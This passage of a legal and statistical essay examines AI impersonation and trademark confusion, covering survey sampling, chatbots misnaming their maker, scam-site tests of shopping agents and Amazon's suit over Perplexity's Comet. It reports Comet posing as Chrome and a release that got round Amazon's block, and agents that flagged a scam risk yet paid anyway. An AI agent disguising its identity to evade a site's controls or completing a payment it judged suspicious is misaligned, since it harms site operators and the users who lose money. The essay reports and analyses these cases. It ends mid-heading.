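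These figures cover every method of impersonation, including ordinary phone calls by human callers, and the FTC's announcement doesn't give a figure for losses involving AI. The trend doesn't settle how much AI contributed either. According to AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, reported losses to all kinds of fraud rose 27% in the same year, from $12.5 billion to $15.9 billion, while losses to impostors rose about 19%. If AI imitations were the main cause of the growth in fraud, one might expect losses to impostors to have risen faster than fraud losses overall.

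The FBI now counts AI-related complaints separately, but it doesn't isolate impersonation. The 2025 report of its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) includes 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of those losses to investment scams. Some of those scams may have used a cloned celebrity to recommend a fund, while others may have used AI only to write the messages. IC3 adds the label "AI related" to complaints about other types of crime, and the label doesn't show what the AI did.

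The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low. Victims can report AI only if they noticed it or found out later, so the most convincing clones are the least likely to be counted. Greisman, an FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, says reported losses are only a fraction of actual losses because many victims never complain. The complaints also can't be used to calculate an error rate like those in the experiments, because nobody knows how many fraudulent calls and messages failed.

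The FBI's other categories include a good deal of impersonation, with or without AI. IC3 reported 2025 losses of $3 billion from business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. Fake technical and customer support cost victims another $2.1 billion. Complaints about people posing as government officials rose from 17,367 to 32,424 in a year, and losses rose from $406 million to $798 million, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

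These totals overlap with the FTC's, according to AARP, so adding the two would count some cases twice. Losses to government impersonators almost doubled in the FBI's figures but rose 17% in the FTC's, so a sharp rise in one agency's complaints may partly reflect where victims chose to report.

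## Can confusion be tested when every output is different?

A trademark survey relies on everyone seeing the same thing. Union Carbide's expert could show a thousand people one picture of an Ever-Ready lamp because shoppers would all see the same lamp. But when two people ask a chatbot for a Guardian article, one may get an invented article and the other an apology.

An expert can make the problem manageable with two measurements. The first is the impersonation rate, the share of realistic uses in which the system produces an output that poses as a trusted entity, which the expert estimates by sampling outputs. The second is net confusion among people who see such an output, which still requires a survey. Multiplying the two gives the share of all uses that mislead someone.

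### A worked example

A newspaper sues a chatbot company whose service handled 50 million sessions last year. The newspaper's expert randomly samples 10,000 sessions and finds 12 in which the chatbot presented made-up content as the newspaper's reporting.

The impersonation rate is 12 / 10,000 = 0.12%. With so few cases chance matters a good deal, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.21%. (The formula for the Aldermoor survey would give 0.05% to 0.19%, which is slightly too low, because it assumes that chance errors are symmetrical and for rare events they aren't.)

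The expert then shows the 12 articles to readers, using the same text without the newspaper's name as a control, and finds net confusion of 40 percentage points. So 0.12% × 40% = 0.048% of sessions mislead the user, or 24,000 out of 50 million. If only the impersonation rate is uncertain, the range is about 12,000 to 42,000.

The 40% is an average, and some of the 12 articles may fool most readers while others fool hardly anyone. If the newspaper's lawyers picked the most convincing article, the survey would measure how bad the problem can get. Using all 12, or a random selection if there were hundreds, measures how often the articles users actually received fool readers. Recruiting more readers wouldn't make the 40% much more precise, because part of the uncertainty comes from having only 12 articles.

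Counting the 12 is also difficult because neither side can do it alone. The company has the chats, but only the newspaper has the archive that would show it never ran the article. Accurate quotations from the newspaper don't count.

### Which number matters in court

The newspaper will emphasise the 40% and the company will emphasise the 0.048%. Existing cases mostly favour the newspaper. The Lumos appeal depended on how customers would react to the nail products, not on how many would come across them, and in the Getty case a single watermark in Britain was enough.

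The company's figure is also flawed because it falls when unrelated use of the chatbot grows. If the chatbot gains 50 million sessions from people who want help with spreadsheets, the figure drops from 0.048% to 0.024%, although the same 24,000 readers have been misled.

But the 40% isn't enough by itself. A model with hundreds of millions of users will eventually produce almost any sentence, and a rare output that only one person saw is a poor reason for an injunction, however many survey respondents it confuses. A defendant in England can argue that its infringement is too trivial to matter. Stability did not use that defence in the High Court, but the next defendant probably will, and the judge will then need something like the 24,000.

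The total also matters for monetary awards and for claims of damage to a mark's reputation. Getty lost its reputation claim partly because it had no such total. American law is less clear, since an "appreciable number" of buyers could mean a share or a headcount. Judges who rely on surveys have usually treated it as a share of the people the survey represents, which again suggests using the 40%.

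The 40% figure is best used to decide whether outputs of this kind are likely to confuse, and the 24,000 figure to decide whether the problem is big enough for a remedy and how large the remedy should be. The 0.048% figure is more useful to engineers comparing two versions of the same chatbot.

### When the sample finds nothing

Getty's side made about 2,600 attempts to get a watermark from the two later versions of Stable Diffusion, and all of them failed. This limits how high the watermark rate could have been, though it can't prove the rate was zero. If each attempt has a probability p of producing a watermark, the chance of 2,600 failures in a row is (1 − p)^2,600, which is 5% when p is about 0.12%. At any higher rate, the experiment would have produced at least one watermark more than 95% of the time.

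Under the statistical rule of three, the approximate upper limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts that found nothing, here 3 / 2,600 ≈ 0.12%. This figure combines attempts on two versions of the model. If each version received half of the attempts, the limit for either one alone would be about 0.23%.

The limit applies only to prompts like the ones Getty's side used. The rule of three assumes that every attempt is a random draw from one population, but these prompts were hand-picked. Other prompts can give different results, as the four watermarked pictures Getty got from the later versions show. Since Getty's prompts probably exaggerated the problem, the rate in ordinary use was more likely below 0.12% than above it, but that conclusion rests on the experts' opinion and the rule doesn't add support for it.

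Repeating a prompt also provides less information than it seems to. Stability's own unsuccessful experiment made 4,000 requests to each version but used only 1,000 real prompts. If the requests were independent, dividing 3 by 4,000 would give an upper limit of 0.075%. But the experts agreed that some prompts produce watermarks often and others hardly ever. If requests with the same prompt succeed or fail together, Stability made only 1,000 independent attempts per version, and the limit is 0.3%. Even a rate of 0.075% would mean about 180,000 watermarks among the 243 million pictures on Stability's website.

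### Whose prompts, and who has the logs

The right prompts to sample are those that people typed into the disputed system during the period in dispute. The 10,000 real prompts in the Getty case came close. The two sides agreed on the method and Getty chose the three days, so Stability could not pick days that favored it. But the prompts came from people using later versions in March and April 2025, who may have wanted different things from the people who tried version 1 in August 2022. The sample also left out people who had downloaded the model to their own computers.

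Prompts from another system's users are weak evidence of how people use the system in dispute. Getty's expert, Farid, looked at a public forum where people use Midjourney, a rival image generator, and first reported that some had entered Getty's captions as prompts. In cross-examination he accepted that he had probably found no exact copies of the captions and that Midjourney was not a particularly useful comparison.

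When the impersonating outputs are rare, an expert can get a much more precise estimate by searching in the likely places. In the newspaper's case, a keyword search might find a million sessions in which someone asked for a news article. The expert draws 5,000 of them and finds 300 impersonating outputs, or 6%. That suggests 60,000 in total, the same as 0.12% of 50 million, but the interval narrows from 31,000–105,000 to 53,000–67,000. The expert should also draw 5,000 of the remaining 49 million sessions in case the search missed something. If none of these is an impersonation, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of about 29,000 there.

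Software can screen some of the sessions, but people have to check whatever it flags because real cases are rare. A program that wrongly flags one innocent session in a thousand will wrongly flag about ten in a sample of 10,000, almost as many as the 12 real cases.

The company that runs the chatbot usually has the logs, and an outsider can't get them without a lawsuit. Before then, a newspaper that thinks a chatbot is impersonating it can only test the chatbot with its own prompts, and the company will argue that those prompts were designed to produce the impersonation. Even a lawsuit may not produce every log. If a law firm runs Cohere's Command model on its own computers, Cohere may never see the chats. Logs also contain other people's private conversations, so a court will probably want the company to remove names and hand over only a sample.

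If no logs survive, the expert can run sampled prompts through the model again, given access to the version in dispute. This shows what the model tends to produce, but not what any user saw. Because some prompts are much more likely than others to make the model produce confusing output, running 10,000 prompts once each will usually give a better estimate of how often the model does so than running 1,000 prompts ten times each.

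### Chatbots that name the wrong maker

Researchers have come closest to measuring this kind of error in chatbots that misstate who made them. Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, once appeared to tell a user that OpenAI had developed it and supplied a link to OpenAI's developer site. iFlytek blamed training data that many companies use.

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 language models on 77 questions such as "Who are you?" They collected questions online and had a language model reword them. Some of the rewording switched languages, so that a model from an English-speaking country got questions in Chinese and vice versa. Another language model sorted the answers into types of mistake. Seven models, or 26%, made at least one mistake, though Spark by then made none. Most of the mistakes were about who had created the model.

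The 26% is the share of models that made a mistake, not the share of answers that were wrong, because the researchers stopped questioning each model after its first mistake. A model that misnames itself 1% of the time has a 54% chance of failing within 77 questions, if the questions are equally hard. Later studies use different measures.

| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Models that made at least one mistake in up to 77 questions | 7 of 27 |
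| *Just Ask* (2026) | Models that claimed a different developer | 11 of 41 |
| *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) | Wrong answers from four reasoning models asked who they were | 4 of 320 |
| Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA* | Conversations in which a model directly claimed a wrong identity | 0% to 82%, depending on the model |

The 82% comes from a test designed to cause mistakes. Krishna and Jain hid the question in stories, puzzles and pictures, ran ten conversations with each of up to 12 prompts, and had an AI agent press the model with up to three follow-up questions. Getty's prompts had a similar purpose. None of the four results is a rate of impersonation in ordinary use, because nobody has shown how often real users ask a chatbot who made it, or how they phrase the question.

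Li and colleagues also surveyed 208 people, who said that a chatbot's mistake about its identity would damage their trust more than an error of logic would. But the survey told them that the chatbot was wrong, so it measured how people react once they know about the mistake. To measure confusion, the researchers would have had to show people a chat and ask who, if anyone, they thought had made the chatbot. The rate of confusion might well be high, because many companies build products on OpenAI's models, and a customer of a small firm has little reason to doubt its chatbot when it says that it comes from OpenAI.

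The researchers disagree about the cause. Li and colleagues blame hallucination, because the seven models' writing differed statistically from that of the models they claimed to be. That is decent evidence that the seven aren't relabelled copies, but it doesn't rule out that a developer trained its model on another model's answers, as Krishna and Jain suspect.

### After an update

Krishna and Jain's results also show how quickly a measurement can go out of date. Moonshot's Kimi claimed a wrong identity in 61% of conversations in version K2.5 and 11% in K2.6. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen fell from 74% to 14% between two versions. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers trained the newer models more firmly on who they are, but didn't test this.

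The law treats versions of a model separately. Smith assessed each version of Stable Diffusion from its release date, because nobody could say when it had first produced a watermark. A test of this month's chatbot is therefore weak evidence about last year's, and a company that fixes a problem still has to answer for the earlier version. Changing the filters or the operator's standing instructions can matter as much as changing the model.

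A sensible routine is to run the same sampled prompts after every update and add a fresh sample of recent ones, because users change and a developer may have tuned the system to the old prompts. Small differences between versions may be due to chance. If impersonating outputs fell from 12 in 10,000 sessions to 4 in 10,000 after an update, that would be a two-thirds reduction, but a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time even if nothing had changed.

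The tester also has to know which model is answering. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a check of 96 services that sell access to named models, done by comparing each service's one-word answers with profiles of 94 models. The check matched 92 services to the model they advertised. Of the other four, one was serving Google's Gemma 4 under another model's name, and two gave results that changed from one run to the next. Eighteen of the 92 matched services answered detectably differently from other sellers of the same model. An expert who tests a chatbot's model through a reseller should name the reseller and ideally confirm that it is serving the right model.

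### Simulated readers

A few hundred people can judge 12 fake articles, but judging thousands would be slow and expensive. One proposal is to replace the people with language models, each told to answer as a person of a certain age, income and so on.

Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, tested this on 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had said how likely they were to buy new personal care products. The researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs. When they asked a model for a score from 1 to 5, it nearly always chose 3, while most people had chosen 4 or 5. The results improved when the model answered in its own words and software compared the answer with a reference sentence for each score. With this method, the correlation between the simulated and human panels on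 which products were more appealing reached 90% of the correlation between two halves of a human panel.

One of their side experiments should worry a court more than the main result reassures it. When they left out age, income and other personal details, the spread of simulated scores came very close to the real one, but the correlation fell to 50%. The simulated panel was much worse at telling one product from another, and net confusion depends entirely on telling the disputed item from the control.

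Confusion may also be harder to simulate than purchase intent, because it is a mistake rather than an opinion. The model may detect that The Guardian never ran the article, or infer that the question is a test, when the person it is imitating would not. It then has to estimate how a hurried reader would go wrong. Maier and colleagues tested purchase intent and, briefly, how relevant people found a product, but not whether people knew who made it.

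Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, are more sceptical. They combined 50 people's choices between COVID-19 vaccines with varying amounts of AI-generated answers. Adding human answers brought the estimates closer to the truth, but adding AI answers didn't, and with most models it made them worse. This is because a larger sample reduces chance error but not bias, so adding simulated readers doesn't correct a mistake they all share.

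One proposal is to correct the AI answers with a smaller human sample, which reduced the data needed by between 24.9% and 79.8%. In a simplified example, an AI panel judges 1,000 fake articles and puts net confusion at 52 points. For 100 of those articles, people put net confusion at 40 points, while the AI panel had put it at 50. The expert subtracts the 10-point difference from 52 and reports 42. This is the most promising way to use simulated readers for varied outputs, provided that the expert picks the 100 articles at random and the human answers are good.

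That condition is getting harder to meet, because paid survey respondents can paste the questions into a chatbot. If a fifth of the people in the Aldermoor survey did this, and the chatbots gave the same answers about the disputed chat as about the control, net confusion would fall from 16 points to about 13. Subtracting the control result corrects for guessing but not for the missing human reactions. If the chatbots were better than people at spotting that an agent was posing as the bank, the survey would understate confusion further. Showing the chat as a video and asking for spoken answers would make cheating harder, though not impossible.

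The trademark profession has been cautious about automating these judgments. INTA's *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Likelihood of Confusion Analysis* (2026), which the International Trademark Association commissioned from FTI Consulting, covers the use of AI by officials who compare applications for new marks with existing ones. INTA knew of no trademark office with a fully integrated AI system for this task, and the report recommends that AI assist examiners, who would still make the decisions. Its framework compares two fixed marks, so it doesn't address a chatbot that prints an accurate name above a false article.

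### AI evidence in American courts

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already governs expert testimony based on a simulated panel or on software that flagged impersonating outputs. The judge must find that the testimony will help, rests on sufficient facts, and reliably applies reliable methods to the case. A simulated panel would probably fail if it had been checked only against surveys on unrelated subjects, such as toothpaste, but would have a fair chance if the expert had checked it against human answers about the disputed outputs.

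Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when someone offers AI output without an expert. In June 2025, the body that oversees the federal rules approved publication of a proposed Rule 707, which would have applied the same standards to "machine-generated" evidence. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the problem was already affecting criminal cases.

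In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to recommend the rule for now. The committee's redraft (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026) refers to "artificial intelligence" instead. It requires notice to the other side and, except in unusual circumstances, an expert to explain how the system works. In June the overseeing body returned the rule for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

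The delay matters little for confusion surveys, which almost always come with an expert, but it matters more if a company's marketing manager testifies about a ChatGPT answer predicting that customers would be confused. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no current rule squarely prevents such testimony. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) summarises his proposal to extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to the output of AI systems. The committee had thought hearsay a poor fit because nobody can cross-examine a machine. Under Bellin's proposal, a judge could still admit some AI output through exceptions, but would need a reason to admit the manager's ChatGPT answer.

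## What if the one misled is another machine?

Software can be misled by an impersonation as well as carry one out. A shopping agent may buy a lookalike product instead of the brand its user asked for, and a website may admit an agent that presents itself as an ordinary browser. Judges developed the confusion tests for people, and lawyers have begun to argue about whether those tests apply when no person saw the impersonation.

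### No human, no confusion

*AI Chatbots and Trademark Confusion*, an August 2026 opinion piece in IPWatchdog, argues that a brand has no trademark case when software chooses the product for the buyer. Trademark law asks whether a buyer is likely to be mistaken about who made something, so there has to be a buyer who can make that mistake. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the best noise-cancelling headphones under $300 may never see a list of products. The software reads the reviews, complaints and return data, and then chooses. According to the piece, the software never mistakes one product for another, so nobody is confused.

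Part of the complaint is that brands will lose sales to rivals with better reviews, even when nobody is confused. That may well happen, but it has little to do with impersonation, and trademark law has never protected businesses from losing sales this way.

The rest of the argument treats the agent as the buyer. *Agentic AI*, an article the law firm Bird & Bird had published a month earlier, took the different view that the average consumer is probably the person who wrote the prompt. Suppose someone asks an agent for running shoes by Fellmark, a fictional brand, and it orders a pair with a similar name and logo from another seller. On that view, the agent is something like a catalogue that can also place orders, and the question is what its user believed.

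Often the user sees the product before paying. Hetherington (2025), in *Should brand owners target AI shopping tools over consumers?*, describes an OpenAI agent that fills the basket but leaves the user to confirm the purchase. A user who looks at the lookalike and approves it is confused in the ordinary way. Hetherington thinks shoppers may pay less attention than usual when they rely on AI within a trusted shopping site, which would help the brand's case. Tom's Guide's *I used ChatGPT to shop online* describes how its writer used ChatGPT to find shops and then bought from a fake version of a swimsuit company's site, believing it was the official one. OpenAI said it knew of a small number of potentially deceptive sites in its shopping results and had acted against them.

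The argument is stronger when the agent completes the purchase alone. If the user asked only for the cheapest box of washing powder, the brand played no part in the choice, and it is hard to see whom a lookalike has misled. If the user asked for Fellmark, the user relied on the name but never saw the seller's version of it before the sale.

Bird & Bird also points out that a use of a mark that only a machine sees can infringe, as when a company bids on a rival's name as a search keyword. The keyword cases help brands less than they seem to, because the bids led to advertisements that people saw, and judges asked what those people would make of them. Counterfeits are easier for brands to challenge, because section 10(1) of Britain's Trade Marks Act requires no proof of confusion, whether the buyer is a person or a machine.

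### When the parcel arrives

The user sees the shoes only when the parcel arrives, and may then take them for Fellmark's. One issue in the UK Supreme Court's *Iconix Luxembourg Holdings SARL v Dream Pairs Europe Inc* (2025) was whether a mistake that begins after the sale can count.

Iconix owns the sportswear brand Umbro, whose logos have appeared on football boots in Britain since 1987. From 2018 Dream Pairs sold footwear there through Amazon and eBay under its own logo. The trial judge found a very low degree of similarity between the logos and no likelihood of confusion. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It thought the logos looked moderately similar when a person standing nearby looked down at a boot on someone else's foot, and that a significant proportion of consumers would be confused.

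Dream Pairs argued that confusion after a sale matters only if it affects a later purchase. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this. It also said the average consumer need not have bought the goods, so the belief of a passer-by who sees the boots can count. Judges should consider how people would realistically come across the logo. Iconix still lost, because the trial judge had considered those circumstances and the Court of Appeal had no good reason to replace his assessment with its own.

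The ruling greatly weakens the "no human, no confusion" argument in Britain. Fellmark could rely on confusion in the user who opens the box, or in the user's friends, even if software handled the whole purchase. American courts have also accepted claims based on confusion after a sale since the 1950s. But the shoes must still look enough like Fellmark's to mislead someone. A user who sees at once that they are the wrong shoes is not confused, and if a fake shop sends nothing, there are no shoes to confuse anyone. If that shop sold under Fellmark's exact name, section 10(1) should cover it.

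Fellmark would be wise to rely on a registered mark because, as Stability argued in the Getty case, it is uncertain whether passing off covers a mistake that begins only after the customer has chosen.

### How often agents accept a fake shop

Agents are also easier to fool than the opinion piece assumes. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that different models choosing from the same products produced very different market shares. If they were simply following the evidence, they would probably agree more.

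In 2025 the security company Guardio asked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. According to Guardio's *Scamlexity*, Comet bought the watch in some runs and refused or left the checkout to the user in others. Guardio sells protection against such scams and did not report how often Comet bought the watch, so the test shows only that the mistake can happen.

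In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on six models against rebuilt versions of 363 scam websites and measured how often each agent completed the payment or other final step.

| Type of scam site | Lowest rate among the six models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 11% | 35% |
| Poses as a known brand or authority | 10% | 23% |
| Takes payment and delivers nothing | 16% | 49% |
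| Asks for login details | 4% | 10% |

GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest overall rate and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the highest. The agents completed between 94% and 100% of similar tasks on legitimate sites, so a general refusal to shop doesn't explain why they avoided some sites.

The 10% to 23% rate for brand impersonation isn't net confusion, because the study had no control, such as the same shop under an unrelated name. Wu and colleagues also had no human comparison, and they didn't test the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each rebuilt site showed some sign of the scam before the final step, and the researchers had to add that sign in about half of the cases. Real scam sites may have fewer such signs and so deceive agents more often. But each test began with the agent already on the site, so the rates don't measure how often an agent would reach such a site.

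"Confused" is probably also the wrong word for these agents. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, they recognised 97% of the scam sites. In 220 of the 492 runs in which an agent was deceived, it mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. Agents that raised a concern and continued mostly cited the user's request as their reason, as if an instruction to buy something were permission to accept whatever terms the site imposed.

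Only customers who assume a connection count towards passing off. An agent that notes that a shop looks suspicious and then pays has not assumed one, so under a test based on the agent's belief, the fake shop would escape liability in nearly half of these cases. The user still thought the money was going to a genuine shop and has lost just as much, which is a good practical reason to ask what the user believed.

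The agent's behaviour is still useful evidence. An expert could give it the same request several hundred times, half with the disputed shop and half with the control, which is far cheaper than recruiting shoppers. The difference between the two results would give an estimate of how many users will end up with the wrong shoes. The expert would have to copy the users' real instructions, because small changes matter a lot. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence warning that some websites may be scams, the deception rate fell by 24 points across the three models they tested.

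### An agent that browses as Chrome

Comet was also the subject of a dispute about an agent concealing that it was an AI. Its Assistant can shop on Amazon from the user's account. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to keep to the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026).

Amazon's complaint against Perplexity alleges that its Comet browser sent websites the same user-agent string as Google Chrome, so that Amazon's systems saw an ordinary customer, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Comet runs on Chromium, the open-source code that Chrome is built on, which may explain part of the resemblance, but Amazon said that other browsers with agents use distinct strings. Amazon noticed the problem in August 2025 and blocked Comet on 19 August. It says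 Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that got round the block. Whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string is in dispute.

On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser" (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued four days later. Perplexity called this bullying and said Amazon wanted to protect its advertising business.

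On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a temporary injunction. It barred Perplexity from using Comet or any other agent in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site, and ordered it to destroy the data it had collected there, according to Search Engine Journal. She relied on a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, which had kept using Facebook with users' consent after Facebook told it to stop. No court had applied that decision to AI agents before, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The injunction never took effect because the appeal courts suspended it (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, 2026).

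The Ninth Circuit cancelled it on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the judges asked who had accessed Amazon's computers. When someone uses the Assistant, the user's browser fetches the page from Amazon. The Assistant sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The Assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon's computers under the statute, which applies to persons, because the software is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The only remaining candidate was the user, who had an Amazon account.

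The judges added that this is mainly a criminal statute, so courts should resolve doubts against liability. Amazon's reading might have made ordinary shoppers accomplices. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak.

This reasoning is closely tied to Comet's design. The result might be different for an agent that ran on its maker's servers and contacted Amazon from there, and the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could exercise enough control over the Assistant on different facts. They also did not consider tort claims, and said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists trespass, interference with contracts and the ban on bypassing technical locks among the remaining legal theories. The case went back to Chesney's court.

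### Why Amazon did not argue confusion

Amazon pleaded only the federal statute and its Californian counterpart. It made no trademark claim, although its main grievance was a false identity.

A trademark claim would have been a poor fit. The name in the string was Google's, so any claim would have belonged to Google. Comet's users knew which browser they were using. No shopper saw the string, so it could not have made shoppers think Google had made or approved anything. The string also didn't hide who the customer was, since users shopped with their own accounts and money. The only mistake it caused was taking a machine for a human, which trademark law hardly addresses.

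Misleading a machine can still cost its owner money. Amazon's advertisers pay to reach people, so Amazon has to detect and remove machine views before billing. It claimed losses of well over $260,000 from Comet.

The computer-access statutes seemed to avoid these problems. They protect the computer's owner, and liability depends on whether the owner authorised the visitor, not on what anyone believed. But the case then depended on who had entered the computer, and the disguise played no part in the analysis. The Ninth Circuit described the missing string as the core of the dispute, yet its decision would have been the same if Comet had identified itself and Amazon had objected.

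Calling the agent a tool would help Fellmark, because if the user visits the shop with software's help, it is natural to say that the user also buys the shoes. The ruling covers only access to computers, so it doesn't bind a judge in a trademark case, but a defendant who argued that the agent was the real customer would have to explain why the user counts as the visitor but not the buyer.

### What a signature can prove

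A digital signature is much harder to fake than a user-agent string. The company behind an agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the secret key and that nobody altered it on the way. If the signed text includes the time, an eavesdropper can't usefully resend a copy of the request later.

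A confusion survey estimates how many people would believe a claim of identity. A digital signature lets a website check whether the claim is true for a single request, before payment and without an average consumer or a control group. A user could also sign an order such as "Fellmark shoes, size 9, up to £120", which would later show what the user had authorised. That record is badly needed because companies have no common standard for who bears the loss when an agent buys something its user didn't intend, according to Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026).

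An unsigned request may come from a person or from an agent in disguise, so a website operator who wants to exclude agents can't identify them by a missing signature. An agent's maker may prefer not to sign requests if Amazon would use the signature to block the agent. A valid signature identifies the key holder but doesn't show whether the holder is honest.

Fake shops illustrate that last problem. Website certificates prove that a visitor has reached the address shown, but a fraudster can get a genuine certificate for a lookalike address. To protect its user, the agent would need a reliable record of which addresses and keys belong to Fellmark, much as human shoppers rely on the mark itself.

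### The stealth bot bill

In July 2026 three members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would require disclosure. The News/Media Alliance, a trade association for publishers, wrote the bill, according to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*. Rep. Foushee's office (2026) says many AI crawlers ignore industry standards, pose as human users or conceal who they are.

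The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) would forbid two things:

- deploying a stealth bot on a website in a way that is reasonably likely to damage, impair or burden the site's technical or commercial operation
- intentionally making a bot look like a human visitor, where its use is connected with generative AI

A stealth bot is a bot that doesn't disclose its identity and purpose beforehand, in particular through an accurate user-agent string. The definition of a bot expressly includes AI agents, so the bill would cover shopping assistants as well as crawlers. Neither ban requires proof that anyone was deceived.

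The bill would avoid the question on which Amazon lost, because it covers anyone who deploys a stealth bot, directs it or causes its deployment. Perplexity could no longer argue that only the user had entered the site. But a user who tells Comet to go shopping arguably directs a bot too. The drafters probably didn't mean to cover shoppers, and the bill should exclude them. "Burden" on a site's "commercial operation" is also vague. Amazon could argue that an agent burdens it by ignoring its advertisements, even if the agent makes no more requests than a person would. The ban on posing as a human is clearer, though it requires intent, which Perplexity would contest.

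Only the FTC and the states could sue, so Amazon would have to persuade one of them to act. Like the NO FAKES bill, this one will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by January 2027. It doesn't require signatures, so a dishonest operator could still send a false string, though it would risk a penalty of up to $53,000 per violation.

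## Who answers for the impersonation: developer, operator or user?

An AI agent cannot be sued. The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's shopping assistant a tool, and a judge who finds that an agent has posed as a bank must likewise hold a person or company responsible. Trademark owners can sue whoever used the mark (direct liability) or anyone who helped another person infringe (called contributory liability in American law). A direct infringer is liable even if it knew nothing about the false claim, but a helper is usually liable only if it knew about the infringement or wanted it, so AI companies would much rather be treated as helpers.

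### Why the watermark was Stability's

Getty Images could win its English trade mark case only by showing that Stability AI, and not the people typing prompts, had used the Getty and iStock marks in the course of trade. Stability said it had merely supplied a tool. It relied on European decisions, set out in the High Court judgment, that had let other businesses off:

- Google sold advertisers the right to appear when people searched for a brand name. The advertisers were using the name, while Google had only provided the technical means and taken a fee.
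- eBay's sellers, not eBay, used the marks in their listings.
- Amazon stored and dispatched perfume that infringed the Davidoff mark. Only the outside seller intended to put the perfume on the market.
- A former Mercedes-Benz dealer told advertising sites to stop describing it as authorised. It was not responsible for the sites that ignored it.

Under these decisions, using a mark requires "active behaviour and direct or indirect control" of the act that constitutes the use. Stability's barrister, Hugo Cuddigan, told Mrs Justice Joanna Smith that the user was completely in control of the model, then accepted that this was an overstatement. Getty's expert, Professor Farid, contrasted Stable Diffusion with Photoshop, where the person painting places every pixel. With an image generator, he said, "at some point I push a button and I lose control". Users could not choose the training pictures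 or the filters. A Stability witness described filters that checked pictures before customers saw them, and a system that rewrote prompts containing celebrities' names.

Smith held that Stability had used the marks, because its choice of training pictures had caused the watermarks and it was running a business that charged people to generate images. Stability had also weakened its own case by insisting that nobody wants a watermark on a picture, since a user who neither asked for nor wanted a watermark can hardly control whether one appears.

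The judge accepted that Stability had less control over people who downloaded the model, since they could change its code or train it further. But Stability was still responsible for the weights, and from version 2 onwards it had written the code they ran. So a developer can't assume that letting people run its model on their own machines protects it from direct liability in England.

### When the user asks for the name

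Smith did not have to decide who uses a mark that the user requested, because Getty's case excluded such pictures. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) thinks the judgment leaves the question unclear. Parts of the judgment favour the AI company. Smith said that whether people feel responsible for a picture may depend on whether they deliberately sought it. Getty's own barrister had told the Court of Appeal that users who prompt a model for child abuse images, not Stability, commit the offence. Smith replied that watermarks, unlike those images, can appear when nobody is trying to produce them.

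If someone asks an image generator for a handbag with Chanel's logo on it, the user controls whether the logo appears, so Getty's best argument doesn't apply. But the company behind the generator still does more than Amazon did with the perfume, because its software draws the logo, even if the customer requested it. The better view is that a company charging for such pictures uses the mark too, although Chanel would have trouble showing that the customer was confused. Taylor Wessing points out that people are more likely to show others a picture of a branded bag than one spoiled by a watermark, so confusion among the people who see the picture could matter more. It also expects developers to be less keen to filter out brands than watermarks.

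People who type a name into a prompt are not always asking for a fake. A reader who asks Cohere's model for a Guardian article by its headline wants the real one, and an invented article is as unwelcome as a watermark. Smith's reasoning fits that case well and would treat Cohere, not the reader, as the user of The Guardian's name. McMahon's American ruling on use in commerce leads to the same conclusion.

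### Helping someone else to infringe

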